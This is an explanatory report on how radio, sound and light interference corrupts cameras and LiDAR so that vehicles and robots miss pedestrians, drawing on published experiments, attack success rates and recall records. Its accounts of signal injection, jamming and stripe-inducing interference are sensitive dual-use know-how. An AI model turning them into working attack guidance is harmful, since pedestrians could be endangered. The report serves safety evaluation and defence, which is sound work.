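# How electromagnetic, acoustic and optical interference makes robots and vehicles fail to recognise people

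## How machines sense people, and how interference gets in

Robots, driverless cars and driver-assistance systems detect people by using neural networks to process data from sensors, mostly cameras and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light). Physical-layer interference is radio, sound or light energy that changes what a sensor reports without touching its software. A nearby transmitter, a loud machine or a low sun can cause it by accident, and people can cause it on purpose. The main concern is a missed person, meaning someone who is in the sensor's view but not on the list of objects the machine acts on.

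This list comes from the perception stack, a chain that runs from the sensor through signal processing and a neural network to a tracker. Whether a disturbance makes the system miss a person depends on where the disturbance enters the chain and how later stages handle the damaged data.

### From a pedestrian to the brakes

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car with a forward-facing camera, light from their coat passes through the lens onto the image sensor, a grid of millions of photodiodes. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next. Each photodiode collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it. A filter over each photodiode admits only red, green or blue light, so each pixel initially has a value for only one colour. The filters are commonly arranged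 in repeating blocks of four, with one red, one blue and two green.

Many image sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the picture row by row. The sensor reads out one row while the next is still collecting light, so a single frame records a pedestrian's head and shoes at slightly different moments. Converters turn the charge from each pixel into a number, and the numbers travel row by row to a processor along a cable or the copper tracks of a circuit board.

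The processor corrects the dark level of the pixels and estimates each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours. Because this estimate relies on the fixed order of the colour filters, it is correct only if every row is in its proper place. The processor then adjusts the white balance and reduces noise. Cameras also adjust exposure automatically, and some contain a motion sensor whose readings control image stabilisation.

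The finished image goes to the detector, the neural network that locates and labels objects. A typical detector proposes many boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a score between 0 and 1. Software then discards every box that scores below a fixed confidence threshold and merges boxes that cover the same object.

The remaining detections go to the tracker, which links them from frame to frame and estimates how each object is moving. Trackers tolerate an occasional miss, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. A tracker will usually keep a pedestrian whom the detector misses in a single frame, but it will drop one missed in many frames in a row, and it can't start tracking one the detector hasn't yet found. A prediction module uses the tracked positions to estimate where the pedestrian will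 be over the next few seconds. The planner compares that path with the car's own and orders braking if the two meet.

### The same pedestrian in LiDAR

A LiDAR sends out a short pulse of laser light and measures the time until an echo returns. The pulse covers the distance twice, so the distance is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the measured time. An echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away arrives after about 133 billionths of a second. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions to produce a set of three-dimensional points called a point cloud. A detector trained on point clouds then searches for clusters with the size and shape of a person, and its detections go through thresholds and tracking as the camera's do.

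A LiDAR may register a person as only a few points. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues used an automotive LiDAR that scanned in four layers, with pulses half a degree apart at its fastest setting. At 20 metres, the pulses are about 17 centimetres apart, so a person half a metre wide would return roughly three points per layer. Current sensors produce much denser scans, but a distant person still accounts for only a small share of the points.

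A LiDAR has no separate signal for a failed measurement. Petit and colleagues note that when no echo comes back, the sensor reports nothing in that direction. If interference suppresses an echo, the result therefore looks the same as open road. Many vehicles guard against such gaps with sensor fusion, which combines data or detections from several sensors. The camera may then still detect a person who is missing from the LiDAR's point cloud.

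### Where radio energy, sound and light enter

| Part of the machine | Energy that can enter | First effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lens and photodiodes | Light | Overexposed areas, or false brightness and colour in some rows |
| Image sensor circuits and cable | Radio energy | Wrong pixel values or lost rows |
| Motion sensor for image stabilisation | Sound, radio energy | False motion readings, which blur the image |
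| LiDAR receiver | Light | False points, or real points that disappear |
| LiDAR circuits | Radio energy | An altered point cloud, or a shutdown |

Interfering light enters a camera through the lens, along with the light that forms the image. A strong, steady source can saturate the photodiodes, so they no longer register differences in the scene. A brief flash affects only the rows that the rolling shutter is exposing at that moment, which *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) examines in detail. Light can also interfere through the camera's automatic exposure. Headlights at night may cause the camera to reduce its sensitivity, and Petit and colleagues point out that pedestrians in the darker background can then disappear from the image.

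Radio energy can enter a camera without passing through the lens, even from a source outside the camera's line of sight, because every cable and copper track acts to some degree as an unintended antenna. The energy it picks up becomes a small voltage, which adds to the voltage that carries the picture.

Sound can disrupt a stabilised camera by making the tiny moving parts in its motion sensor vibrate as though the camera were shaking. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the stabilisation then compensates for movement that never happened, blurring an image that would otherwise have been sharp.

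### Why digital checks let corrupted data through

Digital systems routinely check data for errors. The sender calculates a short number, the checksum, from the data and sends both. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that bits have changed on the way. This protects data only in transit. If interference alters the voltage before the converter turns it into a number, the sender calculates a correct checksum for a wrong value and the receiver detects no error. Encryption and digital signatures have the same limit. *SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 publications on deliberate electromagnetic interference, reports that converters currently have no means of authenticating the signals they measure.

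A checksum catches the error on the cable, but the picture can still come out wrong. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *GlitchHiker*, traced the process on a camera attached to a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. The receiving hardware detected damaged rows, discarded them and set an error flag. It then wrote the next good row in the empty place. When the end-of-frame signal arrived, the hardware marked the image as complete and passed it on. In one example, the raw data shrank from 384,000 bytes to 380,928, and the image processor still processed it. Because the remaining rows had moved up, the colour reconstruction applied the wrong filter order to them and produced false colours. The error log filled with messages, but the system still treated the image as valid.

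LiDAR has a similar problem. The sensor that Petit and colleagues tested did not mark its pulses, so it accepted light from another source as its own echo. Some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which makes echoes harder to fake.

### Accidents, jamming, signal injection and printed patterns

Interference can be accidental. For years, owners of Raspberry Pi cameras, webcams and smartphones have reported horizontal purple stripes across their pictures, with no mention of unusual light. Jiang, Ji and colleagues started from these reports and produced very similar stripes in the laboratory with electromagnetic interference. Stray electromagnetic energy is therefore a plausible cause of the everyday cases, although nobody measured it when they occurred.

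Jamming deliberately swamps a sensor until the real measurement is lost. Signal injection deliberately puts false information into the sensor's output, and is called spoofing when the false data look like a real measurement. In one of the 2015 experiments, Petit and colleagues made a LiDAR standing a metre from a wall report additional walls 40 metres or more away. The LiDAR's built-in tracker labelled these false walls as large unknown objects and occasionally as cars.

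According to Jiang, Long and colleagues, an attacker needs detailed knowledge of a system's internal timing to force it into a chosen state, but disrupting it takes far less knowledge and no synchronisation. Disruption may be enough to make a system miss a person, since the attacker doesn't need to decide what the camera will show. Accidental interference also resembles disruption more than it resembles precise control. Similarly, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same perception failure in LiDAR. Intent affects how often interference occurs and how long it lasts more than it affects what the perception stack does with the data.

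Printed patterns belong to a separate field of research. A specially designed sticker or poster can cause a detector to make errors without interfering with the sensor, which still records the pattern accurately. Some attacks combine the two, using interference to make a pattern effective. In one experiment by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, a printed patch affected the detector only when sound also disturbed the camera's stabiliser.

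### Why a neural network fails on an image that a person can still read

A purple stripe across a photograph can stop a detector from recognising a pedestrian whom a human viewer would normally still recognise. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights of the detector's neural network until its output matches the labels on a large set of pictures. This produces features, which are combinations of edges, textures, colours and proportions that tend to occur with the label "person". A stripe adds strong edges where a body has none and replaces the colours of clothing and skin, so the features respond more weakly and the detector's score for "person" falls.

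The training pictures come mostly from working cameras, so the network has had little or no chance to learn that a stripe is irrelevant. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution because they differ in kind from the training data. There is some evidence that this gap helps cause the failures. Lu and colleagues studied vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. When they added images with simulated interference to the training data, the models became more robust and still performed as well on clean images.

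The effect occurs in a simpler form in a touch sensor. In *Phantom Force*, Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) trained a random forest, a simpler method than a neural network, to tell weights apart using readings from a robot's fingertip sensor. Its precision and recall were about 0.95. Electromagnetic interference from a source less than a centimetre from the sensor then raised the measured force about ninefold on average, far outside anything in the training data, and both figures dropped to zero. The result illustrates the mechanism but does not indicate how often it would occur in practice.

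Because the software discards any detection that scores below its confidence threshold, even a small drop in score can make it miss a person. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.50, interference lowers a pedestrian's score from its normal 0.58 to 0.49, and the software discards the detection. A parked car that scores 0.95 would still be detected after the same drop. People who are far away, partly hidden or poorly lit tend to score low even without interference, so the same disturbance is more likely to make the software miss them. Lowering the threshold would detect more of these people, but it would also let through more false detections, and a vehicle that brakes for objects that are not there is dangerous too.

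### Emission and immunity

Engineers were dealing with unwanted electromagnetic energy long before they worked with neural networks. Their discipline is called electromagnetic compatibility (EMC), after the ability of equipment to work in its electromagnetic surroundings without disturbing other equipment. EMC covers both emission, the energy that equipment gives off, and immunity, its ability to keep working while exposed to a disturbance. Laboratories test immunity by applying a known disturbance and watching for malfunctions.

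A camera's data cable can both emit energy and pick it up from outside. *EM Eye* (2024) demonstrates emission by reconstructing the video of embedded cameras from the energy that the image data link radiated, in many cases from more than two metres away. How well the camera tolerates energy picked up by the same kind of link is a question of immunity. A good result for emission or immunity does not establish the other. An emission measurement, for example, records what leaves the device, not how incoming energy affects the picture.

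Compliance with EMC rules also doesn't guarantee protection against deliberate interference. Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which compliant equipment remained vulnerable despite shielding, filtering and grounding. Jiang, Long and colleagues caution against concluding that such devices were badly made. EMC design balances protection against cost, size and performance, and some parts of a circuit are inevitably less protected than others.

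### Experiments from 2015 to 2026

Research on cameras and LiDAR as targets began in earnest with the 2015 work of Petit and colleagues. Besides the LiDAR, they tested a commercial driver-assistance camera and found that light could wipe out part of its image, in some trials for as long as the source stayed on. These were laboratory tests at distances of up to two metres. They measured the effect on the camera as a change in the distribution of grey values, with no pedestrian in the picture, so the study showed that the sensors were vulnerable to interference but not how often a vehicle would miss someone. Later work examined later stages of the sensing process. In 2021 *They See Me Rollin'* showed how the rolling shutter lets light alter selected rows of the image, and in 2023 Jiang, Ji and colleagues interfered with the image cable and tested the effect on four object detectors and two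 face detectors. From 2025 the research widened to robots run by large neural networks. Lu and colleagues simulated eight kinds of interference with cameras and microphones and confirmed their findings on a real robot arm, and in June 2026 Kong and colleagues studied interference with touch sensors. The robot arm was picking up and placing blocks and the fingertip sensor was measuring weights, so these two results are indirect evidence for robots that work among people. In July 2026 *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, by Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, reported physical light attacks against VLA models and found that making such models robust to changes in lighting can leave them blind to colour.

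## What counts as a dangerous failure, and how to read the reported rates

Whether a damaged image or point cloud endangers a pedestrian depends on what error it causes in the machine's list of objects and how long that error lasts. Researchers commonly sort these errors into three kinds. Hiding removes a real object from the detector's output, altering changes its label, and creating adds an object that doesn't exist. These categories omit some dangerous errors, such as putting a person in the wrong place or detecting them too late.

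| Failure | Research term | What the machine may do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed person | Hiding | Carry on as if the way were clear |
| Person in the wrong place | Displacement | Brake too late, or brake for someone outside its path |
| Person with the wrong label | Altering | Predict the wrong movement, or ignore the person |
| Person detected too late | Hiding, for a limited time | Start braking with too little room |
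| False person | Creating | Brake suddenly in front of other traffic |

The harm from a wrong label depends on how the software uses labels. Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist*, a page from an owner's manual, warns that the car's automatic braking does not operate on small wheeled objects such as shopping trolleys. A system with that rule would not brake for a pedestrian it had labelled as a trolley. A warehouse robot that stops for any obstacle would stop for a person whatever label it assigned.

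A system can detect a pedestrian but misjudge their position. According to the same manual, the system may detect a pedestrian outside the car's lane on a bend and brake unnecessarily. It is more dangerous for the pedestrian if the system places them on the pavement when they are in the road.

Detecting a person who isn't there can make a vehicle brake needlessly, which endangers the people in it and those behind it. Records of needless automatic braking give an idea of the harm, though they cover braking from any cause. In an investigation of Daimler trucks, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 347 reports that might relate to needless braking. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. In an investigation of Honda cars, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents.

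### From missed frames to metres

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres each second. If its camera takes 30 frames a second, the car moves 0.46 metres between frames. If the detector misses a pedestrian in ten frames in a row, the car travels about 4.6 metres in that time.

The effect of those metres depends on how much room the car has to stop. Suppose it is travelling at *v* = 13.9 metres per second and brakes at *a* = 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. It needs *v*²/2*a*, or about 12 metres, to stop. Suppose also that with normal detection it would stop just short of the pedestrian. If it starts braking *s* = 4.6 metres later, it hits the pedestrian at √(2*as*), or about 8.6 metres per second (31 km/h). If it would normally have stopped five metres short, the same delay would cause no collision.

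One missed frame usually does no harm if the tracker is already following the pedestrian. Misses are more dangerous when a pedestrian has just come into view, because many trackers accept a new object only after several detections. A few scattered misses at that point can delay braking by more than the duration of the missed frames.

The order of the misses matters as much as their number. A detector that misses a pedestrian in half of the frames over one second may miss every other frame, which a tracker can often tolerate, or it may miss 15 frames in a row, during which the car travels 6.9 metres.

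In their survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, Zhang and colleagues grade attacks by this kind of continuity. The lowest grade is for an effect in a single frame, the middle grade is for an effect in several frames without consistent success, and the highest is for a reliable effect in every frame. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can't receive the highest grade. The survey uses the 90% threshold as a working rule for comparing papers and doesn't present it as a measured safety limit.

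If misses were independent, long runs of them would be common only at a high miss rate per frame. A detector that missed a pedestrian in 90% of frames would miss any given ten in a row about 35% of the time, but at 50% per frame the figure would be about one in a thousand. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because the interference and the pedestrian's appearance both change little from one frame to the next, so long runs are probably more common than this calculation suggests. A paper that gives only the rate per frame leaves out how often long runs occur, which is the figure that matters most for braking.

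Under the survey's rules, a tracker can turn an intermittent false detection of a person into a continuous one, because it keeps tracking the object between detections. Interference too intermittent to hide a real pedestrian may therefore still make the system track one who isn't there.

### Questions to ask of an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which an experiment reached its stated goal, and each paper sets its own goal. A rate of 80% in one paper may describe something quite different from 80% in another. Anyone who wants to use such a figure to judge a machine should ask:

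- Is it a maximum or an average? A maximum comes from the settings that worked best. It is useful for judging what a skilled attacker might achieve. An average over many settings is usually a better guide to accidental interference, although neither figure gives the chance that the interference will occur.
- Does it cover people, or all objects? Suppose a test set contains 900 cars and 100 pedestrians, and interference hides 10% of the cars and 60% of the pedestrians. The rate for all objects is only 15%. It also matters which people took part. Kia lists pedestrians who are short, bent over or in a group among the difficult cases, so a test with one upright adult may give too favourable a result.
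- Did the researchers simulate the interference or produce it physically? A simulation can cover thousands of images, but it assumes that the energy reaches the sensor and has the predicted effect. A physical test checks that assumption, usually in far fewer situations.
- Is it a rate per frame or per encounter? An encounter is the machine's whole approach to a person. A rate per encounter is closer to the risk of a collision, provided that the paper says how long the machine had to miss the person for the trial to count.
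- At what distance? There are two distances to look for, from the source of interference to the sensor and from the sensor to the person. A result with the source next to the camera may not hold across a street, and a result for a person close to the camera may not hold for someone far away.
- Which detector? A result for an older, freely available network may not apply to the one in a current vehicle, which could be either more or less robust. The answer should also include whether the tracker and the other sensors were running.
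- What was the rate without interference? Detectors miss some people in clean images too, and a paper should report how many.

The last question can change the reported rate considerably. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 people in clean images and 50 of the same 100 under interference, including the original 20. A paper that counts every missed person as a success would report 50%. The miss rate rose by 30 percentage points, and the detector lost 30 of the 80 people it had previously detected, or 37.5%. All three figures are correct, but only the last two measure the effect of the interference.

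Even a carefully defined failure rate for a detector doesn't give the failure rate for a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues argue that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm from the whole system. In their analysis, an attack that removes an object from a LiDAR's point cloud leads to a collision only if the LiDAR's data outweigh the other sensors' data when the system combines them. A machine with a single camera has no other sensor that could correct the error.

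### Electromagnetic interference in the public record

US and Japanese vehicle recall and investigation records contain no known confirmed case of electromagnetic interference making a driver-assistance camera miss a person. The nearest cases involve a truck's brake controller and a camera that shows the driver a picture. No confirmed case is known for a robot's person detection either, but these records cover road vehicles, so they are unlikely to include one.

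The brake controller is the EC80, which the US company Bendix makes for heavy trucks. It receives a signal from the trailer, over the power line between the two vehicles, that serves only to operate a warning lamp in the cab. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V915* (2026), which the truck maker PACCAR submitted, describes the defect. When electrical noise is high and the signal is weak, the controller may process a message of the wrong length, which overflows the memory reserved for it and overwrites other data. The anti-lock brakes may then stop working and, in extremely rare situations, the controller may respond to an automated braking request by braking one or more axles incorrectly.

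This is good evidence that electrical noise can upset automatic braking in vehicles on the road, but not evidence of a perception failure, because the error occurs after the truck has decided to brake. The noise was on the vehicle's own power line and required no distant transmitter. PACCAR recalled 220,764 trucks, estimated that about 1% had the defect, and had received no reports of deaths or injuries. Across all manufacturers, NHTSA first put the number of affected controllers at 442,139, but a later copy of its record in Justia's *BENDIX EC80 ECU 9999* gives 744,246.

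MLIT's *リコール届出一覧表* (2012), an older recall notice from Japan's transport ministry, covers 847 Land Rover vehicles with a camera for the area directly in front and to the left. Heat made neighbouring cables expand and contract, and their pressure deformed the cable between the camera and its display. Outside electrical noise could then distort the picture or make it disappear. The ministry recorded five cases and no accidents, and the remedy was a noise filter. The camera fed the driver's display, not a detector, but the noise entered through the image cable, as it did in the laboratory work of Jiang, Ji and colleagues. The case also shows that a cable can lose its protection with use, which a test on a new vehicle would not reveal.

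Manufacturers and test companies treat interference with driver assistance as possible. Kia warns in its manual that its collision avoidance may fail to work normally, or may act unexpectedly, in areas with strong radio waves or electrical noise, but does not say which part of the system is sensitive or how often this happens. *Cars Are One of the Most Electromagnetically Demanding Environments* (2026), an article from the vehicle testing company DEKRA, gives emergency braking after a wrong detection as an example of what interference could cause, but cites no incident.

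Regulators have records of missed people and needless braking with causes other than interference. MLIT's *改善箇所説明図*, a diagram for another Japanese recall, describes faulty software that could fail to detect stationary vehicles and pedestrians, so the automatic brakes might not act. In a 2026 recall of Hyundai vehicles, the front-camera software could brake too early. Consumer Reports (2026) gave a total of 376 reports, including four rear-end crashes and four injuries. For many other events, the cause is harder to establish. MLIT's *運転支援システムの特性や限界を知ってみよう！* (2025), a public notice about the limits of driver assistance, explains that automatic braking can, in rare cases, act needlessly when certain surroundings and conditions coincide.

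### Why a log may not reveal interference

The Bendix recall shows how hard it can be to trace a failure to electrical noise. According to Bendix's *24E086 Chronology*, the company began to receive a small but growing number of reports in 2023. The effects varied from truck to truck, partly because different software versions arranged their memory differently, so the same noise could overwrite different data or do nothing noticeable. Engineers checked the stored fault codes and found none showing that the anti-lock system had stopped, while some wrongly indicated that the truck was due for maintenance. The company identified 56 warranty cases that might be related.

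According to PACCAR's account in NHTSA's file, Bendix commented in November 2024 that data from the trucks' internal network did not support the conclusion that PACCAR vehicles had the same defect. But nine days later, PACCAR's safety staff learned that Bendix was adding those vehicles to the recall.

A missed person could leave even less evidence. If the perception stack accepts a damaged image as valid, nothing triggers a fault code, and its object list shows an empty road. The interference may last only a second, so to identify it afterwards an investigator would need the raw sensor data from that moment and preferably a measurement of the electromagnetic surroundings. Without them, the crash may look like an ordinary detection error or a driver's mistake. Near misses may never be investigated. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare, though it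 is some evidence that they are not a common and obvious cause of crashes.

### What Waymo's crash record measures

The safety of driverless cars is much better documented. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has published analyses in which its cars had substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is strong evidence about safety in the cars' usual driving conditions, including whatever everyday interference they met.

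A crash rate does not measure immunity to rare interference, because nobody knows how many of the miles driven involved any. Suppose, for illustration, that a crash record covers 100 million miles, that strong interference affects one mile in a million, and that a pedestrian steps in front of a car once in every thousand miles. The record would then include about 100 miles with strong interference and an expected 0.1 pedestrians stepping out during them, so it would most likely contain no such encounter. A car that always failed to recognise pedestrians under interference could therefore have the same crash rate as one that never failed.

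The record also applies only to one combination of sensors and software, which in Waymo's case includes cameras, LiDAR and radar. It can't replace a test of a delivery robot that relies on one camera. It is even less informative about deliberate interference, because an attacker can choose a place and time at which a pedestrian is crossing.

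## Electromagnetic interference with cameras

Crash records contain little information about rare interference, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Six papers from 2023 to 2025 give the main figures on how radio energy affects cameras. They show that interference can damage an image badly enough for a detector to miss people, but only one reports how many people the detector missed. None tested a camera that a vehicle or robot uses to avoid people.

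### How a stray voltage becomes a coloured stripe

The cable between a camera's sensor and its processor carries the picture as bits, with a high voltage for a 1 and a low voltage for a 0. The receiver compares the voltage with fixed thresholds to distinguish them. When the cable picks up radio energy, the induced voltage can push a 0 above the upper threshold or a 1 below the lower one, so the receiver reads the wrong bit.

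Camera cables have some protection against electromagnetic interference. They send each signal along a pair of wires, and the receiver reads only the difference between the two, so a disturbance that affects both wires equally cancels out. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang and colleagues measured both wires during interference and found that it affected them unequally, so part of the disturbance remained in the difference and damaged the data. They also exposed three points in the camera's electronics one at a time, shielding the other two, and stripes appeared in the image only when they exposed the cable.

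When the receiver discards a damaged row, the later rows move up and no longer match the colour filters that the processor assigns to their new positions. The table shows the effect of losing rows 2 and 5.

| Position in the image | Filters the processor expects | Row that arrives there | Filters of that row | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue and green | 1 | Blue and green | Correct |
| 2 | Green and red | 3 | Blue and green | Wrong |
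| 3 | Blue and green | 4 | Green and red | Wrong |
| 4 | Green and red | 6 | Green and red | Correct |
| 5 | Blue and green | 7 | Blue and green | Correct |

In the misaligned rows, the processor treats green measurements as red or blue, and red and blue measurements as green. Green values are usually the highest, so the red and blue in the picture increase, the green decreases, and the rows turn purple. This purple stripe ends at the next lost row or, if there isn't one, at the bottom of the image. If two neighbouring rows are lost together, the filter order stays correct and no stripe appears.

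White, grey and black contain equal amounts of the three colours, so the swap doesn't change them. Jiang and colleagues confirmed this on a colour test chart, where the grey squares looked the same inside a stripe as outside it. A pedestrian's black coat would therefore stay black, while their skin and anything colourful behind them would change colour.

A person also looks shorter when some of the rows showing them are lost. The memory that holds the image still contains the previous one, so some old rows remain at the bottom. These distortions are hard to see when only a few rows are lost. When Jiang and colleagues made a camera lose many more, parts of people disappeared, and the face detector found fewer people in some examples and more in others.

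Interference can also leave noisy dots in the image by changing pixel values without destroying any rows. In *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that these dots were barely visible in the raw data but became much more prominent after colour reconstruction. This is probably because the processor uses each wrong value to estimate the colours of neighbouring pixels.

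### Why CCD sensors fail differently

The stripes come from CMOS sensors, which are used in phones, dashcams and most other cameras. A CMOS sensor usually digitises its measurements on the chip, so the cable carries bits, and rows are lost when those bits are damaged. A CCD (charge-coupled device) is an older type of sensor still used in surveillance, medicine and industrial inspection. It moves the charge from each pixel across the chip to a shared output circuit, and the signal remains a continuously varying voltage until it reaches a separate converter. Interference on this path changes the brightness of whichever pixel's signal is passing through at that moment. The converter digitises the altered voltage as it would any other, so the image is wrong but no rows are missing.

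In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) exploited this to insert pictures of their choice into the output of 15 commercial CCD cameras. Earlier researchers had produced noticeable changes only in the dark, but *GhostShot* also worked in normal light. In one test, Ren and colleagues inserted false people into 60 dark scenes, and three detectors found them every time at a confidence threshold of 0.5. A machine with such a camera could therefore brake for someone who isn't there.

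Ren and colleagues used interference to hide fires from fire detectors. In one combination of detector and test images, the share of fires found fell from 63% to 8%. This suggests that interference could also hide a real person from a CCD camera, but they did not test that, so their results give no rate for it. They also asked 40 volunteers to pick out the false images. In traffic scenes the volunteers missed 55% of them, so an investigator reviewing footage after a crash may not notice the interference.

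The same team saw no comparable effect in CMOS cameras. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later came closer in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, where they produced semi-transparent red, green and blue bands across a CMOS camera's picture without losing any rows. They think it highly likely that the interference acts directly on the sensor's pixels, but have not established how. Their control was much coarser than in *GhostShot*, as they could make the bands denser or sparser but did not draw a person or any other chosen object.

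The researchers displayed 93 street scenes on a screen and photographed them with and without the bands. The clearest change was in recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds. Recall fell from 71.9% to 51.3% for a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used detector, but only from 74.2% to 73.5% for Faster R-CNN, a slower one. The researchers labelled people separately from cars, buses and other objects but published results only for all objects together.

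The bands reduced YOLOv8's recall from 75.0% to 55.5%, but its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, rose from 73.6% to 81.0%. A developer who checked only for false detections would have concluded that the bands improved the detector.

### What the 98.5% in *GlitchHiker* measures

*GlitchHiker* reports the highest success rates for striped images, at 98.5% for object detection and 80.4% for face detection. Jiang and colleagues produced stripes in all eight cameras they tested: three camera kits for hobby electronics, two dashcams, a home security camera, an access control camera and a smartphone.

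For object detection, they displayed 100 photographs from a public driving dataset on a monitor and recorded them with one of the kits and both dashcams. Each recorded image contained one stripe, whose position and width varied. For face detection, they used 100 other images and three other cameras. The table gives the share of trials with each outcome, averaged over the cameras.

| Detector | Any of these changes | Something hidden | Something created | Label changed |
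|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |
| FaceNet (faces) | 80.4% | 64.7% | 15.7% | Not applicable |
| RetinaFace (faces) | 76.3% | 62.1% | 14.3% | Not applicable |

A trial counted as a success if at least one object in the image disappeared, appeared or changed its label, so the success rate can be much higher than the chance of losing a particular person. For example, if each image contained 15 objects and each object had an independent 10% chance of disappearing, at least one would disappear in 79% of images (1 − 0.9¹⁵), which is about the hiding rate for YOLOv5. The true risk for each object may be higher or lower than 10%, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to calculate it.

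The object detection results also combine all types of object, so they don't include a separate rate for pedestrians. The nearest substitute is the face detection test, in which the detectors found fewer faces than before in 62% to 65% of trials. These rates are also per image. In addition, a vehicle has to detect pedestrians whose faces it can't see.

Jiang and colleagues compared the detector's output for each damaged image with its output for the original, so objects that the detector had already missed did not count as hidden. However, they did not report how often the output changed between two undamaged recordings of the same photograph. Detections close to the confidence threshold can appear or disappear without any interference, which may explain some of the reported changes.

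The paper also reports a test on a dashcam mounted in a car, with the interference source attached to the camera. The object detector, Faster R-CNN, missed cars, detected a person who wasn't there and labelled a car as a boat. The paper gives examples from this test but no success rate, and the dashcam did not control the car.

### Missed people in street photographs

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, moved the experiment from a monitor to a real street. They placed a camera on a bridge over a road where gates slowed the traffic, and took 94 pairs of photographs. In each pair, they took one photograph with interference and one without, as close together in time as possible. At least three people labelled the objects in each image.

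They compared three detectors with different designs. YOLOv8 locates and labels objects in a single pass, which makes it fast. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then examines each one. Co-DETR is a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of an image to each other. The researchers tested each detector as published and again after extra training on undamaged images. These are the numbers of people that each one missed in the street photographs because of the interference:

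| Detector | As published | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 35 | 21 |
| YOLOv8 | 35 | 38 |
| Co-DETR | 17 | 5 |

The paper doesn't give the number of people in the photographs, so a miss rate can't be calculated from these counts. The counts can still be compared, because all three detectors were tested on the same photographs. Co-DETR missed about half as many people as the other two before the extra training, and far fewer afterwards.

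After the extra training, YOLOv8 made fewer errors overall but missed slightly more people. The share of images with an error caused by interference fell from 85.2% to 59.6%, and the number of missed cars fell from 87 to 39, but the number of missed people rose from 35 to 38.

Interference made detectors miss people much more often than it made them detect people who weren't there. No detector falsely detected more than five people in the street photographs before the extra training, and none falsely detected any afterwards.

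The counts after extra training may be too favourable. Each damaged photograph was paired with an almost identical undamaged one, and the paper describes no separate set of scenes for testing. The detectors may therefore have been tested on people who also appeared in their training photographs. The researchers also manually removed the errors they did not attribute to the interference, so all the counts depend partly on their judgement.

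### Simulated stripes

Photographing thousands of scenes under real interference is slow and expensive, so some researchers add the stripes with software. The value of their results depends on how closely the simulated images match real ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested their simulation on 100 pictures. They photographed each picture under real interference, worked out which rows the camera had lost and deleted the same rows from an undamaged photograph. They compared the two images using a similarity score in which 1 means identical. Before colour reconstruction, the simulated and real images scored about 0.9, the same as two undamaged photographs of one picture. After reconstruction, they scored 0.80, against 0.87 for two undamaged photographs. The simulation reproduced the stripes but not the noise, and the difference between simulated and real images grew with the number of stripes.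 Such simulations may therefore underestimate the effect of strong interference.

The researchers also ran a range of detectors on the simulated and real images and found no statistically significant difference in performance. They describe the effects of the two sets as indistinguishable, but the test does not support so strong a claim, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 100 pictures.

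In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a simpler simulation on about 10,000 traffic photographs. It swaps colour values in the finished image but doesn't reproduce the noise. They tested three neural networks designed for driving and measured mean average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or draws its boxes in the wrong place. The table shows the average fall in this score compared with undamaged images.

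| Scene | 1 to 6 stripes | 7 to 12 stripes | 13 to 20 stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 10% | 36% | 59% |
| Residential area | 12% | 38% | 61% |
| Motorway | 22% | 53% | 71% |

Liao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the interference has the least effect on city streets because the clutter there makes the networks rely on finer details. Darkness made little difference: with the highest number of stripes, the fall was 64% at night and 63% by day. The networks' ability to mark the road surface fell by only 11% to 14%, although in one example a network marked the oncoming lane as safe to drive in.

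None of these figures applies to pedestrians, because the three networks combine cars, buses, trucks and trains into a single "vehicle" class and have no class for people. The study also counted detections with confidence scores as low as 0.001, which is normal when calculating this measure but far below the level at which a vehicle would brake. A stripe that lowers a detection's confidence from 0.6 to 0.1 might hardly affect the result, even though a vehicle would probably discard that detection.

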